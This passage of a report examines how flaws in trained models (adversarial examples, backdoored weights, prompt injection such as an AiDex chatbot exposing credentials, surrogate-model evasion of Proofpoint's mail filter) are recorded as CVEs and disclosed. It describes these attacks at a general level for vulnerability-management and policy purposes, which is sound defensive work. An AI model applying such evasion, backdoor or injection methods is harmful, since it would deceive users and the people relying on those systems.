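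Because the note is generic, CERT/CC notified no suppliers and lists none. Every field in the CVSS vector is blank, which is the only reason the base score is 0, and the note therefore ranks at the bottom by severity. Leaving the fields blank was reasonable, since a wrong label may be trivial in a photo album but dangerous in a car. The note makes the same point with examples from speech recognition, face recognition and Tesla's Autopilot. In 2019, researchers made Autopilot steer into another lane on a closed course by placing stickers on the road.

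Anyone can easily reproduce the general finding by running the free attack libraries listed in the note (CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) against their own network. CERT/CC estimates the computing time at seconds to weeks on ordinary hardware. The Tesla example is the closest the note comes to describing a flaw in a product, but the note doesn't give a software version.

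### Three product records

A few CVE records do describe learned behaviour in a named product.

| Record | Affected product | Information about the attack | What a stranger could reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-20634 | Proofpoint Email Protection, up to 8 September 2019 | The method, with links to code and slides | The method, on a different mail filter |
| CVE-2019-8760 | Apple's Face ID before iOS 13 | A 3D model that looks like the phone's owner | Nothing exactly, as the model's design is missing |
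| CVE-2025-26644 | Windows Hello in 11 listed Windows products | The general type of attack only | Nothing |

Proofpoint's mail filter used machine learning to score messages and put the scores in the email headers. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) explains that someone who collected enough scores could train a copy of the classifier, then study it to write malicious emails that would score well on the original. This is a surrogate attack like those in the transfer experiments, but against a commercial product. The record links to a public code repository, slides from a conference talk and an ATLAS case study, so the method is unusually well documented. But an outsider would need the filter as it was in September 2019 to find out whether a particular email would have got through.

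The flaw could be either the scores in the email headers or the classifier that an email can fool. Removing the scores would be an ordinary repair that any customer could check by looking at a received message, and it would match MITRE's advice to give less detailed outputs. But it would not change the classifier, so an attacker who found another way to build a copy of it could still use the same malicious emails.

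The record's details also differ between catalogues. The CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634*, the original record, has "n/a" in the fields for supplier, product and version, even though its description names the product and a date. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a copy published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, fills in the product and the version range. It gives two severity scores, 3.7 and 4.3, under different versions of CVSS. NIST labelled the flaw CWE-697, "incorrect comparison", one of the pillars above CWE-1039. CWE-1039 was already two years old, but a search for it will not find this record.

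The Face ID record more clearly concerns a machine-learning model. Apple reported that a 3D model made to look like the phone's owner might unlock the phone, and that it had addressed this in iOS 13 by improving Face ID's machine-learning models. The record does not include the 3D model's material, its success rate, or the number of faces tested. Apple evidently treated retraining as a fix, but outsiders can't tell whether the new version resists only the reported object, similar objects, or most attempts of this kind.

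Windows Hello lets people sign in to a computer with their face or fingerprint. The CVE Program's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in this system in one sentence. Most of that sentence is the title of CWE-1039, in wording that MITRE had replaced five days earlier. The rest is the product's name and a statement that an unauthorised attacker could carry out spoofing (here, passing as someone else) locally.

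Microsoft was much more exact about versions. It listed 11 Windows products, each with the range of affected builds. For example, Windows 11 version 24H2 is affected before build 26100.3775. An administrator can check a computer against this list in seconds and install the update. But the record gives a researcher almost no information for reproducing the attack. It does not specify whether the attack used a printed photograph, a screen or a digital image, or which sensor it fooled. It also doesn't specify whether the update changed the model's weights, the threshold for accepting a match, or a separate check on the camera. CVE's rules do not require a record to describe the trigger, and Microsoft had an obvious reason not to help people attack computers still waiting for the update.

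The record's CVSS severity score is 5.1 out of 10. Microsoft judged that the attacker needs local access but no account, that the attack complexity is high, and that success has a serious effect on integrity. If the complexity alone were changed to low, the score would be 6.2. CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate, and the nearest equivalent is this choice between high and low complexity. An attack that works on 5% of attempts and one that works on 40% could both be rated "high" and score 5.1.

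### How many records are there?

As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in the National Vulnerability Database that discussed a vulnerability in a machine-learning model, the Proofpoint record. They had evidently missed Apple's record, which was almost three years old and explicitly mentions machine-learning models, but the true number was still very small.

Counting records by their CWE label gives a similar result, though the labels are unreliable. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a European vulnerability database, lists six records with that label. Three are GitHub's copies of the other three, so the page covers only three distinct flaws, including one in Windows Hello.

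The second, CVE-2025-3578, concerns AiDex, a product with a chatbot. A user could write prompts that listed other people's credentials and created or changed accounts. The record includes the web address and parameter that receive the prompt, and the version that fixed the flaw (1.7). The flaw fits CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, better than CWE-1039. The confusion is understandable because MITRE's text for CWE-1039 includes jailbreaks as an example and describes them as prompt injection.

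The third record is for a flaw in Snort, a program that inspects network traffic for Cisco products. An attacker could get past the inspection with specially made file transfer (FTP) traffic. Cisco's description attributes the flaw to the program's FTP module and doesn't mention machine learning. Therefore, only one of the three records is about an adversarial example in the sense that researchers use, and that record has the least detail about the attack.

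Prompt injection has more records. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a page run by Luxembourg's incident-response centre, listed 32 in early December 2026, possibly including duplicates. Some of these labels are wrong too. One was applied to a flaw in IBM's operating system IBM i, in which a program calls a library without specifying exactly where it is. The flaw has nothing to do with language models, and IBM may have meant CWE-427, which covers programs that search for files in places an attacker can control.

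Some of the prompt-injection records describe attacks that are easier to reproduce than the Windows Hello one. A record for REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, identifies the affected address and links to a public demonstration. Another, for Amazon's coding service Kiro Web, lists five language models the attack may work with, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, and gives affected dates from 18 May to 30 October 2026 instead of version numbers. Naming the model as well as the product would be just as useful in records of adversarial examples. But Kiro Web runs on Amazon's computers and Amazon has fixed it, so outsiders can no longer repeat the attack on the affected version.

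Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, made a much larger count, using several AI agents to label about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Some agents proposed labels and others criticised them. The agents classed about 1.05% of the records (roughly 1,340) as conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in libraries, and about 0.52% (roughly 670) as adversarial AI.

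The count of 670 and the count of three records with the CWE-1039 label measure different things. Maugeri's agents sorted the adversarial records using the NIST taxonomy, which also covers privacy attacks and chatbot misuse, so many of the 670 may have nothing to do with altered images or poisoned data. The label also does not show whether the flaw is in a model's weights or in the software around it.

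Because the category is so rare, even a small error rate matters. If the agents wrongly gave the adversarial label to just 0.3% of the other records, that would produce about 380 false labels, more than half of the 670. Checking a random sample of 200 of the 670 by hand would estimate the share of correct labels to within about seven percentage points. Missed records are harder to find this way. If the agents had overlooked 600 among the remaining 127,000, a random sample of 200 would contain about one on average, with a 39% chance of containing none.

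Automated labels also depend on how the descriptions are worded. The Windows Hello description is easy to classify because it repeats the title of CWE-1039, although it contains no details of the attack. Automated labelling could miss a better-documented flaw whose description never mentions a model. Maugeri recommends fuller descriptions and wants future studies to also include suppliers' advisories and CWE entries.

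The results are good evidence that conventional bugs in AI software outnumber recorded attacks on models, because the gap is large and MITRE also observed that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from common software weaknesses. They are weaker evidence of a trend. Maugeri found more disclosures with adversarial implications from 2024 onward, but the increase could be due to more chatbots on the market, more people looking for flaws, or a change in how suppliers describe them.

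### Fewer added details since April 2026

Much of the useful information in older records came from NVD's analysts, who added severity scores, lists of affected products and weakness labels. NIST, which runs the database, calls this enrichment. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would stop trying to enrich every record. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST's staff could not keep up with them, even though they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year.

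According to SecurityWeek, priority now goes to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and to flaws in software that federal agencies use or that the government has defined as critical. Other flaws stay in the database, labelled "lowest priority". A flaw in Windows Hello would probably still qualify for priority, but a poisoned model from a small company might not unless attackers had already used it or a federal agency ran it.

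NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the record has supplied one. This removes a check that could expose mistakes. The AiDex record, for example, describes the attacker as a logged-in user, but its severity score of 9.3 is calculated for an attacker who needs no account. Readers who notice such a problem can email NIST to ask for a separate score, which it will provide as resources allow.

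## Should a flaw in a trained model get its own CVE identifier?

CVE numbering authorities have issued a few identifiers for learned behaviour, including one for Apple's Face ID, but they have no agreed policy on when to do so. In many organisations, an identifier triggers a deadline for repairing the flaw. Supporters and opponents of identifiers for models largely accept the same experimental findings but disagree about what would count as a repair and who should carry it out.

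### The rules in force

The CVE Program's current rules, version 4.2.0, have no separate test for AI. Under rule 4.2.3, a numbering authority cannot assign or refuse an identifier solely because a product uses a particular type of technology, such as machine learning. The authority first decides whether a vulnerability exists and then how many there are. The table applies the main rules to the stickered stop sign and to a road-sign classifier with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square.

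| Rule | Stop sign with stickers | Classifier with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2: a vulnerability must affect security | Met if the classifier helps to drive a car | Met in the same case |
| 4.1.6: bypassing imperfect detection does not normally count | Depends on whether reading signs is "detection" | Seldom relevant |
| 4.1.8: a product modified to be malicious may count | Not relevant | The clearest ground for an identifier |
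| 4.2.7: an identifier does not depend on a fix | Possible although no complete fix is known | Possible before clean weights are ready |
| 4.2.11: flaws that can be fixed independently get separate identifiers | Hard to apply | Usually one per backdoor |
| 4.2.13: products that share vulnerable code share an identifier | Other models fooled by the stickers need their own | Products with the same weights share one |

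A vulnerability also has to let someone violate a security policy, and suppliers rarely publish a policy on what their classifier may get wrong. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy. If a company promises that its mail filter misses at most 1% of spam, an attacker who gets 40% through has violated that policy. The researchers add that security analysts may find such policies hard to reason about.

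Rule 4.1.4 normally excludes physical attacks, unless the product has a security feature or a supported claim that covers them. Face ID easily meets this condition, because its purpose is to tell the owner's face from anything else. It is less clear whether the rule excludes the stop sign attack, because the CVE Program's examples of excluded attacks are theft, damage and access to a device's chips, whereas stickers only change what the camera sees.

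### Imperfect detectors and malicious products

The CVE Program's rule 4.1.6 is the most likely ground for refusing an identifier for an adversarial example. It excludes ways around "inherently imperfect" detection, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The earlier wording, rule 4.1.7 in version 4.0, made an exception for products that explicitly claim to detect a specific pattern and fail.

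Every spam filter misses some spam, so an email written to get past one would not normally qualify for a CVE identifier. In the Proofpoint case, including scores in the email headers might count as a specific vulnerability in the implementation, but a malicious email that scored well would not. The existing record can stay because rule changes do not apply to earlier assignments.

The exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques is hard to apply to a classifier. An undefended image classifier works well on ordinary pictures but fails under attack, so a supplier could call it imperfect while a researcher could call it ineffective, and the rules give no threshold for deciding. Reading a road sign is also probably not detection in the intended sense. The rule mentions detection together with exploit mitigation, which suggests it covers tools that look for attacks, such as malware scanners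 and jailbreak filters.

Rule 4.1.8 allows an identifier for a backdoor but does not require one. The rule covers products that someone has modified to make them malicious, and it lists backdoors as an example. "Modified" is not quite the right word for a poisoned model, which may never have existed in a clean form. But the result for users is much the same as when an attacker inserts malicious code into a program before its release.

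Two other rules further limit which flaws can get an identifier. Rule 4.1.7 forbids identifiers for general-purpose malicious code, so a model that an attacker trains and publishes under an invented name might count as malware instead of a flawed product. Rule 4.2.18 forbids identifiers for flaws planted for teaching or research, which excludes the harmless triggers in the GAPERON models and most other backdoors researchers have studied so far.

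### Counting flaws by their fixes

Numbering authorities decide how many identifiers to assign by checking whether flaws are independently fixable, meaning that someone can repair one without repairing the other. This test works well for code. A programmer can repair a flaw in TensorFlow's pooling function without touching one in torchvision's GIF decoder, so the two flaws are separate vulnerabilities. If one error can occur only when another does, rule 4.1.10 treats the pair as one vulnerability.

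The undefended CIFAR-10 network fails on essentially all 10,000 test pictures under attack. A developer could probably correct any one of these errors by adding the altered picture to the training data, and most of the others would remain. Applying the test literally would therefore result in thousands of vulnerabilities for one small network.

A model's adversarial examples might count as one flaw if a complete fix would remove them all. Nobody has such a fix to test, and partial fixes suggest that the examples would not disappear together. The model updates that Angioni and colleagues tested repaired some pictures and left many others vulnerable. However, the developers could not choose which pictures to repair, and "fixable" presumably means that someone can make the repair on purpose.

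The practical answer, under rule 4.2.12, is to assign a single identifier when in doubt. This would naturally lead to one record for each model, covering all adversarial examples of a stated kind, but that record would be hard to close. Suppose a supplier replaces a model that has 44% robust accuracy with one that has 74%. Under rule 4.2.8, the authority may treat the remaining errors as a new vulnerability, which would lead to a series of records, or keep the old identifier for them, which would leave a record that never closes.

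Backdoors are easier to count. A spam filter might learn from one set of poisoned messages to let through anything containing "zorvex", and from another set to let through anything containing "quandle". The developer can delete one set and retrain without removing the other backdoor, so these are two vulnerabilities. If part of a trigger also works, the retraining that disables the full trigger would normally disable the part too, so it doesn't need its own identifier.

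How the rule on shared code applies to models depends on whether weights count as code. If they do, two cars that use the same weights file share one identifier. Two separately trained networks fooled by the same picture should get different identifiers, as two web browsers do when each has its own buffer overflow.

Fine-tuned copies fall between these cases. An authority should assign different identifiers if it is unsure whether two products share vulnerable code, but a single identifier if it is unsure whether two flaws can be fixed independently. It could be unsure of both for a fine-tuned copy of a backdoored model, and so could justify either choice.

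### One identifier for gradient descent

In 2020, Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if the flaw in CERT/CC's note VU#425163, which covers all neural networks trained by gradient descent, received a CVE identifier. They had a precedent in CVE-2004-2761, which identifies a flaw in MD5, an algorithm for computing fingerprints of files. The flaw lets attackers make two different files with the same fingerprint. The CVE Program now lists that record as an example of how advances in computing can create new vulnerabilities.

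Spring and colleagues applied version 3.0 of the CVE rules, but the rule that decided their answer is still in force as 4.2.14. It covers products that are vulnerable because they use the functionality or specification of another product. If there is a secure way to use it, each implementation known to be insecure gets its own identifier; otherwise, they all share one. For instance, arithmetic with decimal fractions has well-known rounding errors, but programmers can handle them safely, so each program that fails to do so has its own vulnerability. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that the rules required a single identifier.

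This step can be challenged. A factory might use a neural network to inspect its own parts in a locked room, where no attacker can supply an input. If that is a secure way to use gradient descent, the rule requires a separate identifier for each product known to be vulnerable. The rule also recommends separate identifiers if the authority is uncertain. Either way, other training algorithms would need their own identifiers, even for the same type of flaw.

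Severity scores are another problem. CVSS scores are meant to reflect the reasonable worst case, and Spring and colleagues chose these values under version 3.1:

| Measure | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | An attacker may be able to submit inputs remotely |
| Attack complexity | Low | Software can automate the attack |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker may not need an account |
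| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | A wrong label can alter what a car or robot does |
| Confidentiality | None | They leave this out |
| Integrity | High | The attacker controls the model's answer |
| Availability | High | A Tesla that changes lanes could crash |

The CVSS formula turns the first four values into an exploitability score of 3.89 and the other four into an impact score of 5.76. Because the scope is "changed", it multiplies their sum by 1.08, which gives 10.42, and caps the result at 10.0.

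An algorithm can be part of almost any product, so its most dangerous use sets the score for all of them. If the network instead sorts a photo album, and an attack affects integrity only slightly, does not affect availability, and leaves the scope unchanged, the same exploitability values give a score of 5.3. Spring and colleagues doubt that 10.0 is reasonable and suspect that the fault lies with CVSS, which also suits industrial control systems and medical devices poorly. They prefer a way of setting priorities that considers who is making the decision.

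The record would also have no supplier. Nobody maintains gradient descent the way a standards body maintains a protocol, so nobody could publish a corrected version, and the record would stay open indefinitely. Scanners could not find the affected products, because suppliers seldom disclose which algorithm they used and may regard it as a trade secret. Spring and colleagues consider one outcome in which the identifier never appears in scan results, and a better one in which owners find that they rely on more vulnerable systems than they had realised and reconsider whether they need them or how to protect them.

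When they discussed the case with CERT/CC's analysts, opinions differed, even among the four researchers. By the letter of the rules, the flaw deserved an identifier, but several people thought it belonged in a catalogue of weaknesses such as CWE. They raised three objections:

- No supplier owns the algorithm.
- Some models never receive inputs from attackers, so the use of gradient descent does not show that a product is exploitable.
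- Many organisations must fix every flaw that has an identifier within a set time, and the only known remedy was to surround the model with other protections.

Spring and colleagues could not tell whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change. The third objection is about what organisations do with identifiers, and an organisation could address it by letting mitigations satisfy the deadline. The second objection is harder to answer because the CVE definition requires a flaw that someone can exploit in a product.

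### One identifier for each trained model

In their other thought experiment, Spring and colleagues give an imaginary identifier, CVE-tee, to a flaw in trained models. The flaw let a T-shirt pattern designed by Xu and colleagues hide its wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, two programs for finding people in pictures. Both had been trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs.

A trained model is more like an ordinary product than an algorithm is. It has a version, someone publishes it, and people may use it for years. A record for a model can also include more specific advice than a record for gradient descent, which could only include general measures such as filtering inputs or monitoring the system. For example, a site that uses one of these detectors to watch for intruders could require staff to wear a uniform and have guards enforce the rule. It could also switch to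 infrared cameras with a model trained on infrared pictures, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt.

Even in this example, the affected product is hard to name. Xu and colleagues did not release their code or specify exactly which weights they had attacked. Spring and colleagues inferred from the paper that two downloadable files were vulnerable, the Faster R-CNN model in torchvision and the YOLOv2 model in a framework called darknet. Unless Xu and colleagues used those same files, this inference predicts that the attack transfers to them, and transfer rates vary too much between models to rely on that prediction without a test. Running photographs of the shirt through both models would show whether they are vulnerable.

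Spring and colleagues also gave the two detectors a single identifier because one shirt fooled both. Under today's rule on shared code, each detector should probably have its own. Faster R-CNN alone has versions for several programming frameworks, with separately trained weights, and tracking them all would be a lot of work.

A more serious difficulty is that, as of 2020, every trained model failed against an attacker who knew its defences. Every product containing a model would therefore have open CVE records, most with a "critical" severity score above 9.0. Spring and colleagues think this could usefully warn people who rely on models for security. They also worry that researchers would see an identifier as a stigma and stop sharing their models, particularly since nobody could tell them which line of code to change.

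They expected at most several hundred such records a year, compared with about 20,000 new CVE identifiers in 2019. The true figure would probably be far higher now, because that estimate predates the practice of publishing large numbers of fine-tuned language models. Giving every model a record would also do little to help a buyer choose between them. A record of one tested attack, such as the T-shirt, is more useful, because one detector may recognise the person wearing it and another may not.

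### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

NVIDIA argues that CVE identifiers should go to the applications and frameworks that load and expose a model, and almost never to the model itself. NVIDIA sells AI chips and supplies models and the software that runs them, so it has an interest in keeping CVE records off models, although its proposal would put more of them on software like its own.

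NVIDIA sorts most proposed records for models into three groups. Some describe bugs in the surrounding software, such as unsafe loading of a model file, which should be recorded against that software. Others describe tampering with weights or data, which it thinks supply-chain checks can handle better. The rest describe statistical behaviour, including susceptibility to adversarial examples, which it does not regard as a vulnerability under the CVE definition. It proposes two tests:

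1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it?

NVIDIA's answer to both questions is nearly always no. The company compares a model to a database in an SQL injection attack, where a website passes a visitor's text to its database as part of a command. The database works as designed when it runs the attacker's command. The flaw is in the website, which should not have passed on the text. Similarly, a classifier that reads a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign has applied its weights as trained. The application should have controlled who could query the model or detected the hostile input.

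The comparison with SQL injection does not extend to the repair. A web programmer can send commands and visitors' text to the database separately, which stops the attack whatever the text contains. No equivalent exists for a photograph, because the attack is in the same pixels as the sign. The application would have to recognise altered pictures, usually with another classifier, which an attacker can also try to fool. Limiting queries can stop an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, but not one who prepares the picture on a surrogate model and submits it once.

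The first test also depends on what the model is for. People buy a road-sign classifier to read road signs, so it fails when it misreads one. If a model's function were only to multiply inputs by weights, no model would ever fail. TensorFlow's pooling function also carried out its instructions exactly as written, and nobody took that as a reason to deny its flaw an identifier.

NVIDIA's second test is stronger, because an identifier for the general fact that neural networks have adversarial examples is useless to an administrator. The evidence on whether these flaws are specific to one model is mixed. Networks share the general susceptibility, but an altered picture that fools one may fail on another, even one that differs only in its initial weights. The Face ID record passes the test easily because it described a flaw in a particular product, and users could act on it by installing iOS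 13.

NVIDIA also describes the purpose of CVE as tracking "discrete, fixable weaknesses". The CVE rules are broader and do not require a fix. Numbering authorities consider whether flaws can be fixed independently when they count vulnerabilities, not when they decide whether one exists. Under Rule 4.4.3, they are to assign an identifier if they cannot decide after a reasonable effort, so that people can at least discuss the problem under one name.

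NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights with a deliberate and reproducible backdoor. Such a file passes both tests because clean models do not respond to the trigger and an identifier would tell users which file to remove. NVIDIA still thinks checks on the origin of data and weights are often better. Those checks can keep users from adopting a poisoned model, but they don't warn those who have already installed it.

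The exception also depends on how the weights came about, not only on what they do. A string that reliably defeats a language model's safety training is equally dangerous for the company running the model whether or not someone planted it, but NVIDIA's approach would allow an identifier only if someone did.

### The case for identifiers

Scanning and patching rely on CVE identifiers, so the person who could switch off an affected system may never learn of a flaw described only in a research paper. Service contracts and security policies also refer to these identifiers, and a buyer can look up a product's open CVE records before signing. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, Palo Alto Networks argues that using the established CVE system would be the fastest way to get standards for AI flaws adopted. The company sells security products, but its argument does not depend on that.

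Identifiers have recently lost some of this power. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies in August 2026 that the CVE list is not comprehensive and that they should deal with the gaps. An identifier also no longer guarantees much analysis, because NIST (2026) decided to move its backlog of records published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". These changes weaken the claim that a flaw without an identifier will be ignored, but software still needs a common name to match a warning to a product.

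Suppliers' own decisions are better evidence. Apple issued an identifier for Face ID and Microsoft one for Windows Hello, and both told customers which update to install. Under rule 4.1.1, numbering authorities should agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability. Neither company had to prove that no face or object could still fool its system. These records show that the process can work when a supplier controls the whole product.

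StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* argues against a CVE-like system for models because existing records already create too much noise and AI systems do not behave the same way every time. The complaint about noise has become more pressing. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), speakers said that AI bug-finding tools were already burdening maintainers and numbering authorities with duplicates and false reports. Records for every model would add to that work and rarely lead to a fix.

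The objection that models behave inconsistently is weaker. Kasa and colleagues found that classifiers run at full precision are very consistent. Hosted language models vary much more, but a report can give a success rate over repeated attempts. Flaws in ordinary software that appear only some of the time, such as when two processes access the same file at once, still receive identifiers.

### A playbook still in draft

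The CVE Program has tried to settle these questions. Its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) from August recorded several problems that an informal AI group was discussing. One was whether poor output from an AI product is a vulnerability at all. Another was what to do when a model trained on medical conditions gives bad results after a company repurposes it for business. The group also did not know how to state the affected version of a service that changes daily or more often. Flaws in ordinary AI tools, by contrast, seemed straightforward.

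The CVE Program (2025) reported in January that a survey on the subject had produced "surprisingly mixed results". The group was still trying to define basic terms, including the difference between a model and a system.

By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the draft concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in the code that loads model files. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members wanted a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. They had not decided whether to publish the document as a white paper or a blog post.

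The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook by early December 2026. The revised rules that took effect in August list no changes specific to AI. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, reports an early suggestion within the group to separate two kinds of prompt injection. An attack that only gets past a filter would generally not qualify for a CVE identifier, while one that exposes personal data or hidden functions could.

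The same approach, applied to images, would probably exclude a picture that gets past a content filter and include a mask that unlocks someone else's phone. It would work well where the attack causes an ordinary security failure, but would not help with a backdoored model that nobody has yet built into a product, because there is no application whose data or functions the attacker could reach.

### What counts as a fix, and who owns it

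Musser and colleagues explain in their 2023 workshop report why flaws in models fit poorly into a system built around patches. Developers often cannot predict the flaws before training ends, and retraining may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs without removing the flaw. If a supplier keeps retraining on new data, a flaw may also disappear before anyone finishes writing its record. They still recommend that organisations experiment with extending existing security processes to cover AI.

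If a fix must stop every attack of the reported kind, as the TensorFlow patch did, adversarial examples have no fix and their records can never close. NVIDIA's argument and the unease of CERT/CC's analysts are based on this standard. Apple evidently used a looser one when it retrained Face ID and announced that it had addressed the problem. A numbering authority can accept either standard, but an organisation that must repair every known flaw within 30 days cannot, because it needs to know when it has finished.

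A supplier could make the looser standard exact by stating which attack it tested and what success rate it accepts. For example, it might close a record when a given type of mask unlocks fewer than one phone in 10,000. The threshold would be partly arbitrary, and a better mask could reopen the question. But customers would know what "fixed" meant and could check the claim.

Whether a flaw belongs to the model or the application matters most when many companies use the same weights. It makes little practical difference for Face ID, because Apple supplies the model, software and hardware. The CVE record names Apple's product either way, and Apple has to repair the flaw.

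Suppose instead that a university publishes a model for finding pedestrians and twenty companies build it into their cars. The university can retrain the model but does not know how the companies use it. The companies can add a radar or limit the car's speed, but they may lack the data to retrain the model. If each company receives its own identifier, as NVIDIA's approach implies, customers may not notice that all twenty products contain the same weights. If the weights have an identifier, every company can cite it, as the rules recommend for a flaw in a shared library.

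This is a good reason to assign an identifier if the university's file has a backdoor, because the companies can remove the flaw by switching to clean weights. It is a much weaker reason if the file is susceptible to adversarial examples in general. Almost any replacement would be susceptible too, so the companies would pay to switch and still have the weakness. An attack that works on this model but fails on the alternatives is an intermediate case, where the value of an identifier depends on how well someone has tested the alternatives.

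The university may also have stopped maintaining the model. The rules allow an identifier for a product that no longer receives fixes, with a tag that warns users it is unsupported. The twenty companies would then know that they share a flaw and that nobody else will fix it.

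## What would a reproducible report of such a flaw contain?

A CVE identifier gives everyone the same name for a flaw, but the Windows Hello record shows that it can come with almost no information on how to repeat the attack. Several groups have proposed report formats for AI. These formats share basics such as the model's name and a description of the harm. They differ more in how they handle failures that appear in only some attempts or training runs.

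### Three proposed formats

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, adapt the process by which researchers privately report software flaws to suppliers. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's intent and scope, which the supplier has to set out in a model card, a document that describes the model. Their report template has four parts:

- details of the supplier, the system and the person reporting;
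- a description of the flaw, including whether it is a one-off or a systematic error;
- an explanation of how it contradicts the model card;
- a set of inputs, with the model's outputs.

A single input is enough for a report. But every model makes some mistakes, so the supplier may reject a report on statistical grounds, for example if the reporter picked unrepresentative inputs. The reporter can then appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the supplier's confidential data. After the supplier accepts a report, the system keeps the inputs and reruns them periodically, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next. The process allows for variation between versions, but the template has no field for the number of attempts or the success rate.

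The process was tried in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that the organisers declared the hackers would fail to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model. Participants received a model card and had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. The event is evidence that such a process can work when the supplier has agreed to take part, but it is weaker evidence about suppliers who would prefer not to receive reports.

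In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present an online form that builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for flaw disclosure by outside researchers. The 12 existing reporting systems they compared had between 7 and 53 fields each, of which between 4 and 20 were compulsory. Their form has up to 30 fields, 6 of them compulsory. It produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can send to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

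Developers told the team they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, since the same model may be available on a website, through a programming interface and inside another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The survey's categories also included instructions for "reliably replicating the issue" and information about how widespread or frequent it is. Neither category requires a count of successes and attempts, so a reporter could give the frequency only as "often". As of mid-2026, FLARE-AI was available as a demonstration, and several organisations had promised to connect their systems to it. Its effect on the number and quality of reports remained to be studied.

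Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, propose 15 fields, including the model's details, the root cause, the severity, the affected products and the ways to exploit the flaw. None is for a success rate. To account for changing behaviour, the authors propose recalculating the severity score when a model changes significantly.

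Their worked example fills in most of these fields but is still hard to check. It describes an attack that reveals whether someone's data were in a training set. The record names machine-learning services from Google and Amazon, lists Facebook as the model's creator, and gives the version as "2017". It rates the severity at 9.0 out of 10 but gives no figure for how often the attack works. A reader could not tell which model to test or what result to expect.

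### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, has the most suitable place for a success rate. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American non-profit organisation, runs it. AVID uses "vulnerability" for a recurring kind of failure and "report" for one documented occurrence. AVID's *Base Classes*, part of its documentation, divides reports into four types:

| Type | Evidence |
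|---|---|
| Issue | One example or a handful |
| Advisory | Several incidents, described in words |
| Measurement | A number, with the data and the metric behind it |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical |

A report can also record which threshold or test someone used, as AVID's *auxiliary classes* explains. One vulnerability can have several reports, so a researcher could file separate measurements for a released classifier and for retrained copies of it. AVID's example is gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, which it says two reports measure with different data and metrics. In AVID's *Database*, however, the second report it cites, R0002, is about another model, so the intended report is probably R0003.

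The database has grown quickly, but mostly through automatic imports. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities and only ten reports. By 23 March 2026, that year's report numbers had reached 709, with a few missing. Many of the new reports are CVE records for ordinary bugs in AI software. Hundreds of others are results from garak, a program that runs sets of attacks against language models, with a separate report for each set and model. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people have found and reported flaws.

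The 40 vulnerabilities all date from 2022 and 2023 and include the evasion of Proofpoint's mail filter, the poisoning of the malware-scanning site VirusTotal, and backdoors in mobile apps. Majumdar writes in *What's New in AVID* that AVID has stopped adding new vulnerabilities because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. AVID has also narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, such as language models and the software built on them, so a new report about a road-sign classifier would apparently be out of scope.

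### What suppliers accept

A good report also needs someone to receive it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that the research firm Gartner lists as suppliers of AI products and found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of them (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often the policies explicitly included or excluded some types of flaw.

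| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a language model) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues describe adversarial examples as being in scope 80% of the time, which is four of the five mentions they found. Those four companies are 1.5% of all 264, and the six that include data poisoning are 2.3%. More companies than this are probably willing to accept reports, because a company whose policy does not mention AI may still treat such a flaw as an ordinary vulnerability. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has fixed prompt-injection flaws although its policy doesn't mention them. The figures are from 2025, when companies were revising these policies often.

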